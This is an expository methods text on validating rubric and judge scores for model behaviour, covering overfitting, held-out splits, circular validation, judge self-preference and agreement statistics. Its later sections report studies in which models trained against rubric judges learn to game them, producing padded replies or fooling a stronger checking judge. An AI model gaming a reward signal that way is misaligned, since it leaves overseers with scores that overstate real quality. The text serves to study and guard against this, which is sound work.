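Researchers can overfit a score without running a regression. Suppose the researcher who wrote the sycophancy score compares it with a reader's ratings of 30 transcripts and finds a disappointing correlation. The researcher rewords the item on missing objections, adds an example to the judge's prompt, raises the coefficient for dropped answers from 3 to 4, and keeps each change that improves the correlation. The researcher is slowly searching for the best fit to those 30 ratings without counting the attempts.

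The size of the effect depends on how much the attempted scores differ. On 30 transcripts, the correlation between a worthless score and the ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.19. The best of 100 unrelated worthless scores will have a correlation of about 0.45 with the ratings, on average. If the 100 scores all correlate with each other at 0.9, as similar weightings of the same items often do, the best will average only about 0.15.

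The number of items also limits how much adjusting the weights can overfit. No coefficients can fit a given set of data better than least squares does. With 30 transcripts and three items unrelated to the independent judgments, least squares explains 3/29 of the variance on average, a correlation of about 0.3. Hand-set coefficients on a short list of items are therefore fairly safe from overfitting, even after many revisions. This limit doesn't apply to changes in the items, the judge's prompt or the set of transcripts, because each change can produce a new set of ratings.

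Choosing a cut-off can also inflate agreement by chance. A laboratory that tries every possible cut-off and reports the one with the highest agreement has fitted one more parameter to the data. In a small sample, moving the cut-off past two or three transcripts can make a mediocre result publishable.

### What to hold out

How a test set is separated from the fitting data matters more than its size, though researchers usually describe it by size. The table lists common ways to separate the two for a score of model behaviour.

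| Held out | Success suggests the score will work on | Still shared with the fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | more replies to the same prompts | prompts, scenarios, models |
| Prompts | new wordings and questions of the same kind | scenarios, models |
| Whole scenarios | new situations | models |
| Models | models outside the original set | scenarios, unless these are new too |
| Later dates | future models and users | whatever has not changed since |

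Replies to the same prompt are not independent evidence, because they tend to have the same faults and the reader tends to judge them by the same standard. Suppose a researcher collects ten replies to each of 40 prompts, and the score's errors on replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the average error, those 400 replies provide about as much information as 400/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 73 independent replies.

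Splitting the replies at random makes this worse, because replies to the same prompt end up in both the training and test sets. If prompts asking for feedback on poems produce both empty praise and high sycophancy ratings, the fitted coefficient for empty praise can include the effect of everything else that is flattering in those replies. The coefficient will still seem to work on the test replies, because they answer the same prompts. The researcher should put all the replies to a given prompt in the same set. For multi-turn tests built from templates, all the replies from a given scenario should stay together.

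Similar problems occur with whole datasets. Cao and colleagues took their test pairs from the same datasets as their fitting pairs, so a coefficient that exploited the style differences in RM-Bench would have passed the test.

Success on new replies also doesn't imply success on new models. A score may work well for eight models that flatter users through praise but fail to detect flattery in a ninth that accepts every false premise, because no item covers that behaviour. With 500 replies from each of the eight models, the researcher has 4,000 replies but still only eight examples of models. A better test fits the score on seven models, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each model, examining the worst of the eight results as well as the average. Mosier used a separate term, validity generalisation, for testing weights on a different population.

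If the score is meant to monitor future releases, the researcher can fit it on older models and test it on newer ones. This is usually a harder test than holding out models at random, because models released in the same period often have similar training methods and styles.

### RubricForge and its held-out tasks

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a system that tunes a rubric's wording to labels. The paper's main benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and a program checks the final state of the database to decide whether the agent succeeded. RubricForge leaves the judge itself unchanged. It gives a language model the transcripts that the current rubric misjudged, with their correct labels, and asks it to rewrite the judge's rubric.

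Quinn and colleagues used 85 transcripts to rewrite rubrics, 26 to choose among the rewritten versions and 62 for the final test. They kept all the transcripts of a task in the same group, so none of the test tasks had appeared in the other two groups. On the 26 validation transcripts, the generic rubric they started from was right 17 times and the best of its revisions 20 times, an improvement of 11.5 percentage points. On the 62 test transcripts, the two rubrics were right 45 and 48 times, an improvement of 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). Some shrinkage is to be expected, since they chose the revision by its validation result.

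Only ten of the 62 test transcripts were successes, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have been right 52 times. Neither the new rubric nor the generic one did better than that, and each identified only two of the ten successes.

Quinn and colleagues put more weight on false passes, where the judge approves a failed transcript. These fell from nine to six among the 52 failures. That is a reduction of one-third, though the paper describes it as "roughly half", and it comes from three airline transcripts. On a second benchmark, which simulates online shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The new rubric ranked the shopping results somewhat better, but its scores were further from the true ones on average.

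The test held out only tasks. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as both agent and judge throughout, and the transcripts came from the same two agent designs and the same benchmark. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the rubric would help another judge or catch another agent's failures. The labels are a strength because they come from a program that inspects the database and, unlike a language model, is not swayed by fluent text.

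### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation gives a fair estimate of the performance of one fixed procedure. If a researcher uses it to compare ten penalty strengths and reports the best result, that result is too high for the same reason that the best score among 100 weightings is. Mu and colleagues' choice of weight decay and the per-benchmark settings of Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting are milder cases of the same problem.

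Nested cross-validation separates choosing from testing. With 200 transcripts, the program might work as follows:

1. Set aside 40 transcripts.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation within the other 160 to choose a penalty.
3. Fit the coefficients on all 160 with that penalty and predict the 40.
4. Repeat with a different 40 until every transcript has had its turn.

The coefficients will differ between the five rounds, and the penalty may too. The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of penalty. To get the final coefficients, the researcher runs the procedure once more on all 200 transcripts.

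Nested cross-validation works only for choices that a program can make again from scratch in each round. An author who has read all 200 transcripts cannot rewrite an item as if 40 of them were unseen. Hand-set scores should therefore be tested on transcripts that their authors have not seen, preferably ones that someone else collects after the authors have finished.

### Preregistration and worn test sets

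Preregistration means recording a dated plan before seeing the results. For a hand-set score, the plan would fix the items, the judge and its prompt, the coefficients and any cut-off. It would also specify which transcripts count, what the reference judgment is, which statistic the researchers will report and what value would count as failure. Han and Kim preregistered their prediction about rankings, so readers can be sure that it failed. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which findings the researchers predicted.

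A test set also becomes less useful each time someone uses it to make a decision about the score. Suppose 20 versions of a score all have a true correlation of 0.60 with the reader's judgments. On a test set of 100 transcripts, each version's measured correlation would have a standard error of about 0.06. The highest of the 20 measured correlations would average about 0.72 if their errors were independent, and about 0.65 if the errors correlated at 0.8. A team that reported the highest correlation as held-out performance would overstate how well the score agrees with the reader, even if it used no test transcripts to fit a regression.

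Even a harmless analysis can lead to overfitting to the test set. Quinn and colleagues removed each of RubricForge's five items in turn and measured the effect on the test transcripts. Accuracy rose from 0.774 to 0.790 without the item on tool use. They kept the item, but anyone who dropped it because of this result would need a new test set to measure the benefit. Public benchmarks become less reliable in the same way, as many teams use the results to make such decisions.

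The simplest protection is to keep one held-out set unseen, use it once, and collect another for the next version. If collecting new sets is too expensive, the researchers should at least report how many versions they tested on the same one. It also helps if the person who holds the labels reveals only whether a version passed a threshold fixed in advance, because small chance improvements then have less influence on later choices.

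### Training a model to raise the score

All of these designs assume that the replies do not change in response to the score. The assumption fails when a developer uses the score as a reward. Training then pushes the model towards replies that the score overrates, including kinds that were too rare to matter when researchers validated the score.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed this process with two judges. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts and used GPT-4o-mini to rate the items. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, which has its own physician-written items, and had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the replies. Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

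In a second experiment, with science prompts, Claude's score fell more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. By then the model was producing long replies full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training every reply reached the length limit.

The test prompts and their items were new, but GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. A developer who had held out prompts but kept the same judge would have concluded that training was still working. A judge that was too lenient by a fixed amount could not explain why the two curves diverged, since it would raise its whole curve equally. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors might have changed as the replies changed, and they ran each condition only once.

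To counter this, they left out a random selection of items at each training step, so that no single item was always worth exploiting. Dropping about half of them raised Claude's average score over the last 200 steps by 2.0 points on the medical test and 7.0 on the science test. Changing the coefficients did not help. A method that gave more weight to the items that best separated the model's replies scored 27.0% on the medical test, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. It may have concentrated the reward on the items the model was learning to exploit.

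Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from omissions in the rubric. To assess the judge, they measured the share of items it had newly credited since the previous check that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

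Better ratings did not solve the second problem. On the medical prompts, the panel compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, it rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

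The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria for what a reply should contain, and less than 9% to criteria for errors or unwanted content. With training, the share of criteria that replies satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. HealthBench would not have revealed the problem, because it also puts about three-quarters of its weight on what a reply should include, and the trained model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties or changing the category weights, but they tested neither. They also had only one training run per condition and no human judgments of whole replies.

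*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome of training depends on how accurate the reward is among the best replies. A correlation over ordinary replies is weak evidence of that accuracy, so before training begins, a developer should also check the score on the strongest replies available. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) compared two training methods that used the same rubric score from GPT-4o-mini. The method with the higher training score (0.564 against 0.549) did worse with a separate judge (0.271 against 0.317), so choosing by the training score would have picked the worse model.

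### The limit of held-out ratings

A separate judge only partly protects against overfitting. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which the training judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The trained model learned to produce replies that also fooled the stronger judge that checked them, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

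The same limit applies without any training. In the earlier example, a reader's dislike of an informal tone inflated the fitted coefficient for empty praise. Suppose the researcher holds out new prompts, scenarios and models and asks the same reader to rate the responses. If praise and informality still occur together, the inflated coefficient will predict those ratings better than the correct one. The held-out test will accurately show that the score predicts this reader's ratings, but it will not detect the inflated coefficient.

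## Circular validation, where score and check share a source

Validation is circular when, for example, a score is checked against the same reader whose dislike of an informal tone shaped its coefficients. Testing on fresh transcripts reveals overfitting, but not a bias that the score shares with the reader, because the bias affects both the score and the reader's judgments on those transcripts too. Adding another 10,000 transcripts would only make the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise.

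### Criterion contamination and double dipping

Personnel psychologists met this problem when they checked hiring tests against later performance at work, which they call the criterion. A supervisor who knows that a new employee did well on the test may give that employee better assignments, or excuse a mistake that would count against someone else. The performance rating will then agree with the test partly because the supervisor saw the result. Psychologists call this *criterion contamination*. Testing more employees doesn't help as long as supervisors keep seeing the scores.

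Neuroscientists call a related error *double dipping*, which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience*. For example, a researcher might pick the part of the brain that responded most strongly to faces in a scan, then use the same scan to report how strongly it responds. Chance helped that part get picked, so the reported response is too large. A second scan would correct the estimate, which makes this kind of double dipping closer to Cureton's tags than to the contaminated supervisor. In both errors, though, the same source supplies the claim and the evidence for it.

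### A model of shared error

A small model shows how much a shared bias can inflate a correlation. Let T be how sycophantic a reply really is, B the bias of a model judge, and each E a separate random error. The score S comes from the judge's item ratings, R is the same judge's overall rating, and H is a human reader's overall rating:

S = T + B + E₁

R = T + B + E₂

H = T + E₃

If T has a variance of 1, B and each E have a variance of 0.5, and all of them are uncorrelated, then S and R each have a variance of 2, of which they share 1.5. They therefore correlate at 1.5/2, or 0.75. The score correlates with the human rating at only 1/√(2 × 1.5), or 0.58.

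The score's correlation with the truth is 1/√2, or 0.71. The human comparison gives a lower figure because the reader also makes random errors, which researchers can correct for if they know how reliable the reader is. The circular comparison gives a figure that is too high, and the error grows with the bias.

| Variance of the judge's bias | Score and truth | Score and same judge | Score and human |
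|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

A more biased judge therefore produces a higher correlation in a circular check. Averaging many overall ratings from the same judge also raises the correlation, from 0.75 towards 0.87 when the bias variance is 0.5, although the score hasn't changed. Even if the judge's ratings contained only bias and noise, S and R would still correlate at 0.50.

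### One judge, or two from the same family

The simplest way to make a check circular is to have one judge rate both the items and the whole reply. If the judge misses that a reply dropped a correct answer, it marks item C as absent and is likely to rate the whole reply as less sycophantic too, so the two ratings agree because they share a mistake. The automated evaluation of Rule Based Rewards had this weakness because the judge used for the reward also produced the test ratings.

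Repeating the ratings with a different prompt is hardly better, as Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi found using the GER-Eval framework in *Learning to Judge* (2026). They tested five language models as evaluators on four datasets that already had human ratings. Each model applied the human-written rubrics twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o.

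| Texts rated | GPT-4o with itself | GPT-4o with people, no examples | GPT-4o with people, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies (USR) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Replies to instructions (HelpSteer2) | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Biomedical summaries (SumPubMed) | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o agreed with itself almost as well on biomedical summaries as on news summaries, yet its agreement with people was far worse. Someone who had only the first column would have little reason to suspect a problem. (The paper's text puts the human correlations for HelpSteer2 at about 0.8 to 0.9, but its own table gives the lower figures above.)

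Using two judges from one company is a less obvious version of the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If a question has three wrong options and two models pick among them at random, they match a third of the time, so a higher rate suggests they err for a common reason. Errors were substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

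A larger model from the same company may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models repeated nearly all of a cheaper judge's confident errors. It also tested each vendor's higher-tier model, and the errors remained correlated.

### Judges that are also under test

The judge can also be the same model as the one being tested. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this especially worrying because it can directly undermine an evaluation. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can recognise their own text and that they favour it. A judge may also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the wording is the most familiar to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of the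 research that Wataoka and colleagues connected self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a judge.

This would also explain why the preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* cites 2025 work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, and Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found that judges favoured models from their own family in rubric-based evaluation. The second result matters most for hand-set scores, because it means that splitting a judgment into rubric items doesn't remove the preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has since examined the question in medicine.

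A judge model that rates models from its own family highly may be right, since those models may be better. To separate preference from quality, researchers need either tasks with answers that a program can check or outside ratings of the same outputs.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), 162 people made images, job-application messages and funny acronyms with help from one of six GPT or Claude models. GPT-5, which was one of the six, rated the results from 1 to 5. For each task, three members of the lab provided outside ratings of 54 submissions on the same scales, without knowing which model had helped or how GPT-5 had rated the result.

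| Submissions made with | GPT-5's average | Human average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.16 |

The paper prints the last figure as 0.15, probably because of rounding. The human raters also preferred the GPT submissions, but by 0.12 points, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). GPT-5's ratings also followed the human ratings less closely for GPT submissions (a rank correlation of 0.18) than for Claude submissions (0.48). The published p-values imply only about 27 cases per family, so chance could easily produce this difference too.

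Excluding the judge from the tested models is only a partial remedy. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models could play the controller in a real flight's radio exchange. They excluded GPT-5.5 so that it could serve as the judge, but the models it rated included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4 received the highest overall rating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on the main measure of word overlap with the real controller. The judge may have favoured a related model, or it may have recognised good instructions that were worded differently from the controller's. This can't be determined from the published figures, because they don't include the human ratings for each model.

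*Preference leakage* is a similar bias in which a judge favours a model that appears unrelated to it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines it with three models: one generates training data, a student learns from that data, and a judge rates the student. If the judge is related to the generator, it may rate the student's replies too highly because they share the generator's habits. Formally, leakage is the amount by which this rating exceeds that of an unrelated judge of similar ability. A researcher who tests a small company's model with a large company's judge could therefore wrongly assume the two are independent, when the small company trained its model on the large company's outputs. Checking for this requires knowing where the training data came from, which outsiders often can't find out.

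### The score's author as the rater

Human ratings remove the circularity only if the human rater is independent. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) studied whether models warn users that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. Four models received the same statistics in two kinds of prompt, one asking for an academic assessment and the other for management advice. Claude Opus 4.7 rated all 480 replies from 0 to 3, and those rated at least 2 counted as cautious. Between 92% and 100% of the academic replies were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the advisory ones.

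Claude Opus 4.7, the judge, was also one of the four tested models. To check its ratings, Okumura rated 50 replies himself without seeing its scores. The two sets of ratings agreed in 90% of cases, never differed by more than one point, and had a kappa of 0.786. That is strong agreement, but Okumura had written the rubric, so he is the person least likely to notice if it gives too much credit for mentioning a confounder or too little for a plainly worded warning.

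All 50 replies also came from Claude Opus 4.7 answering the advisory prompts, so the check covered one of the eight combinations of model and prompt and none of the academic replies on which the main comparison depends. It couldn't detect a preference for Claude because it included no other company's replies. Okumura acknowledges these limits. He argues that there was no extreme bias because Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar results, but a judge that favoured the whole Claude family would produce the same pattern. The more relevant comparison is with GPT 5.5, which gave cautious advice in 16.7% of replies, against 18.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

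The average ratings on the advisory prompts are less certain, because the ranking could reflect either real differences or the judge's preferences. The two Claude models came first with 1.12 and 1.03, followed by GPT 5.5 with 0.78 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.47. The main finding is more reliable because it compares each model with itself in two conditions. A judge that overrated Claude equally in both could not produce a drop of more than 80 percentage points in all four models.

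### Raters who see the judge's marks

For the human check in the air traffic control study, one expert rated 180 of the replies on the judge's seven criteria, using files that showed the judge's ratings next to the blank fields. The expert's overall ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.71, and the weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.60. Ghazanfari and colleagues warn that seeing the judge's ratings probably inflated this agreement.

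In the shared-error model, even a slight pull towards the displayed score raises the correlation. Suppose the reader forms an opinion H, then moves a fifth of the way towards the score S before writing it down. The recorded rating is 0.8H + 0.2S, and its correlation with the score is 0.73 instead of 0.58. The reader may sincerely believe that the rating is independent. This is the same problem as the contaminated supervisor, and adding replies or experts would not help if the experts all used the same files.

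Anchoring pulls ratings together, so any remaining disagreement is more trustworthy than the agreement. The expert rated replies 0.79 points higher than the judge on average, and the difference might have been larger without the displayed ratings. The observed difference was 0.40 points for replies the judge had rated 4 or 5, and 1.44 points for those it had rated 1 or 2. Part of that increase comes from how the researchers picked the replies, because some replies get a very low rating partly by bad luck, and a second rater will usually rate those higher.

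Raters who know which model they are rating can be swayed by its reputation, even if the judge's ratings are hidden from them. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, each participant read a web page about a model, which was not always the one they then used. Before using the model, participants rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if the page had described a better model than the one they would get, and at 4.79 if it had described a worse one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description had no detectable effect on the quality of participants' work. If a score's author and the human raters have all heard that a certain model is the honest one, their judgments can agree for that reason alone. Removing the model's name helps, but some raters may still recognise the model from its style.

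### Raters who learn the same rubric

The subtlest source of circularity is rater training, which researchers usually regard as good practice. They teach human raters the rubric, give them examples, and correct them until they apply it consistently. If the rubric leaves out part of the behaviour, the raters learn to leave it out too.

The job-application task shows how this can happen. GPT-5 and the human raters used the same four-question rubric, which covered how natural, professional, persuasive and well written a message was. One message with full marks credited a fictional applicant with six straight quarters above 120% of a sales quota and gave precise figures for retention and revenue. The invention was harmless in this exercise, but if real applications were scored on the same four questions, a persuasive lie would score well, and careful human raters who followed the rubric would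 confirm the high score.

The size of the effect depends on how much the rubric omits. Suppose the three items of the sycophancy score cover 60% of the variance in how sycophantic replies really are, and the other 40% comes from unrelated behaviour that no item covers, such as accepting a user's false premise. Suppose also that the score, a trained rater and an untrained reader each add random error with a variance of 0.2. The trained rater considers only the behaviour in the rubric, so this rater's judgments correlate with the score at 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The untrained reader responds to all the behaviour, so this reader's judgments correlate with the score at 0.6/√(0.8 × 1.2), or 0.61.

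Untrained readers are also likely to be less consistent, so the second figure could be lower for reasons unrelated to omissions. Comparison with trained raters is useful for checking that a judge applies the rubric correctly, but it cannot show whether the rubric covers the right things.

### A second judge from another company

Adding a judge from a different company would improve many of these checks. Some researchers treat that as sufficient, reasoning that companies use different data and training methods, so their models should make different mistakes.

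*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a favourable case. The researchers changed a model's personality by adjusting its internal activations, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to rate how strongly its replies expressed traits such as carelessness or warmth. To test that judge, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three human experts rate 200 replies. The raters could not see one another's ratings or how strongly the model had been adjusted. Each AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the experts' average, and the mean rating was 3.28 for each judge and 3.29 for the experts.

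Here the second judge added little, because the first was already accurate. The task was also unusually easy, because the researchers had pushed each trait from suppression to strong exaggeration. In a related test, GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for carelessness ranged from 0.7 to 96.2 out of 100. Ordinary replies differ much less, so judges would find them harder to tell apart. All the judges, including the experts, used the same rubric, so the experts could have missed anything it left out.

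Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of judges in a panel of ten. Ten such judges are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges, by the same formula that reduced 400 related replies to 73 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same error correlation could never raise this above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system was significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

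Even a correlation of 0.21 between judges' errors can mislead a researcher who assumes it is zero. In the shared-error model, each judge's errors have a variance of 1. If two judges share 0.21 of that, their ratings correlate at 1.21/2, or 0.61. A researcher who assumed their errors were separate would infer that each judge correlates with the truth at √0.61, or 0.78, but the real figure is 0.71. This is only an illustration, because 0.21 is an average over one panel and some pairs of judges will share more. If a single judge supplied both ratings, the same reasoning would give √0.75, or 0.87, so using a second company's judge does reduce the problem.

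If the second judge is the best available model, the errors it makes are more likely to be ones the first judge makes too, and a comparison between the two will miss them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models, and concluded that models are converging in their mistakes as they improve. A stronger judge also makes fewer errors, which may well outweigh this drawback.

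The pattern also appears across different kinds of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested specialised rating models from two vendors, built on different base models, alongside ordinary language models. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. This could happen without any shared bias if the human labels were noisier than the judges. Unclear instructions or a common reluctance to give top marks could also explain it, and the data cannot separate these explanations. One vendor says its model may read scope and negation too literally. Telling the language models to pay attention to both didn't solve the problem, and they still gave lower ratings than the human raters.

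Adding a judge from a second company helps most with self-preference, because the two judges are likely to favour different models. If a GPT judge and a Claude judge both rank a Gemini model first, neither is favouring its own family. If each ranks its own family first, the researcher learns that the ranking depends on the judge. A second judge doesn't help with biases that both judges share, such as a preference for long or cheerful replies.

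Disagreement between judge models from different companies is therefore more informative than agreement. In another GER-Eval experiment, Siro and colleagues had different models apply a rubric written by either GPT-4o or Llama. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters give each text the same score and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. For biomedical summaries, the correlation was below 0.2 on all 14 items. A researcher who had relied on GPT-4o's agreement with itself would have learned that something was wrong, but not which model to trust or whether the summaries were just too similar to tell apart.

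The models agreed much more on dialogue, at 0.73 to 0.81 on Llama's items and 0.40 to 0.78 on GPT-4o's. The human ratings suggest that this agreement was mostly warranted, since all five models correlated with people at about 0.8 on the same dataset when they used the human rubric. Without those ratings, nobody could have told whether the agreement came from a bias that all the models shared. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes before relying on their consensus.

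## What agreement between raters shows

Human ratings can expose mistakes that model judges share, but people make mistakes too. Researchers therefore often have two or more people rate the same transcripts and report how closely they agree. Close agreement shows that the ratings are *reliable*, meaning that another rater of the same kind would probably give similar ones, but the ratings could still be wrong.

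### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of transcripts to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that guessing also produces agreement. Two people who each say yes at random to half the transcripts will agree on about 50% of them.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

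κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

For a yes/no item, Pₑ is the product of the two raters' shares of yes answers plus the product of their shares of no answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits yes/no items. On an ordered scale, *weighted kappa* gives larger disagreements more weight, usually by squaring the distance between the two ratings:

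weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two raters sort 90 replies into no flattery, some flattery and strong flattery, and each uses every level 30 times. They agree on 60 replies and differ by one level on the other 30. Plain kappa is 0.50. The average squared difference is 0.33, compared with 1.33 by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.75. If all 30 disagreements had been between no flattery and strong flattery, plain kappa would still be 0.50, but weighted kappa would be 0.

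Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, so alpha works for labels, ordered scales and numbers. It also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, because it uses whatever pairs of ratings exist for each transcript. Transcripts with only one rating have no pairs, so they don't affect the result.

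The *intraclass correlation* is the usual measure of agreement for continuous totals such as the sycophancy score S. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. Suppose those differences have a variance of 4, differences in rater severity add 1, and random error adds 1. The absolute-agreement version is then 4/6, or 0.67. The consistency version ignores constant differences between raters, so it is 4/5, or 0.80. Consistency is enough for ranking replies, but a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement.

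| Ratings | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Yes/no items, two raters | Cohen's kappa, with separate rates for yes and no |
| Ordered scales | Weighted kappa, or alpha with ordered distances |
| Missing ratings, or more than two raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Continuous totals | Intraclass correlation |

### Rare behaviour

Two raters check 100 transcripts for dropped correct answers, with these results:

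| | Second rater says yes | Second rater says no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater says yes | 2 | 3 |
| First rater says no | 3 | 92 |

The two raters agree on 94% of the transcripts. But each says no 95% of the time, so they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Alpha is also 0.37.

Many statisticians consider such a low figure unfair. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* illustrates how kappa falls when one answer becomes very common, even if the raters are as accurate as before. If two raters each detect 95% of dropped answers and wrongly report one in 5% of other replies, with independent errors, they agree on 90.5% of replies however common the fault is. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the replies have the fault and 0.25 if only 2% do.

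Another objection is that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, including those that were not guesses. *Measuring agreement among several raters* attributes this objection to Kilem Gwet. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but sets Pₑ to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. For the 100 transcripts, Pₑ falls from 0.905 to 0.095, and AC1 is 0.93.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compared kappa with several alternatives and recommended the B-statistic. The B-statistic is the sum of the squared agreement counts divided by the sum of the products of the raters' totals for each category, which here is (2² + 92²)/(5 × 5 + 95 × 95), or 0.94.

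One of their test cases shows the drawback of these alternatives. Two raters both say yes to 90 of 100 subjects and disagree on the other ten, so they never agree on a no. Kappa is −0.05, while AC1 and B are both about 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala count this in favour of AC1 and B, because both are close to the observed agreement of 90%. But the rare answer may be the one that matters, and a reader who saw only the 0.89 would not know that the raters never agreed on a single case of it.

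The kappa of 0.25 is a useful warning because, when only 2% of replies drop a correct answer, most of these raters' flags are false alarms (49 false and 19 real in the earlier example). Kappa depends on how common the fault is, so it is a poor measure of the raters' skill, but it shows fairly well how far their ratings can be trusted on this collection. Kappas are not comparable between collections in which the fault occurs at different rates.

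Reporting separate rates for the two answers avoids most of the dispute, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in 1990. If both raters say yes to a transcripts, both say no to d, and they split on b + c, then

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

In the 100 transcripts, when one rater reports a dropped answer, the other agrees only 40% of the time (4/10), compared with 97% (184/190) when one rater reports no dropped answer. *Analysis of agreement between measures of subjective cognitive impairment and probable dementia* accepts kappa on its own when the yes and no totals are fairly balanced, but not when they are skewed.

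There is also little evidence about the rare answer, since only eight transcripts received a yes from any rater. The kappa of 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.2, and it would have been 0.52 if the raters had agreed on one more yes.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliable ratings

Random errors in human ratings also lower their correlation with a score. In 1904 Charles Spearman published a correction:

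corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Here, reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. Researchers can estimate it by correlating the ratings of two comparable raters. To find out how well a score as it stands tracks the truth, they should correct only for the human raters' errors by setting the score's reliability to 1.

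In the shared-error model, the truth accounted for 1 of the 1.5 units of variance in the human ratings, so their reliability was 0.67. The ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the score. Dividing this by √0.67 to correct for the ratings' unreliability gives 0.71, which is the score's actual correlation with the truth.

The researcher can also correct for random error in the judge's score, which had a reliability of 0.75. The full correction gives 0.58/√(0.67 × 0.75), or 0.82. This is how well the score would do if the judge rated every reply many times and the researcher averaged the results, so it overstates the validity of single ratings.

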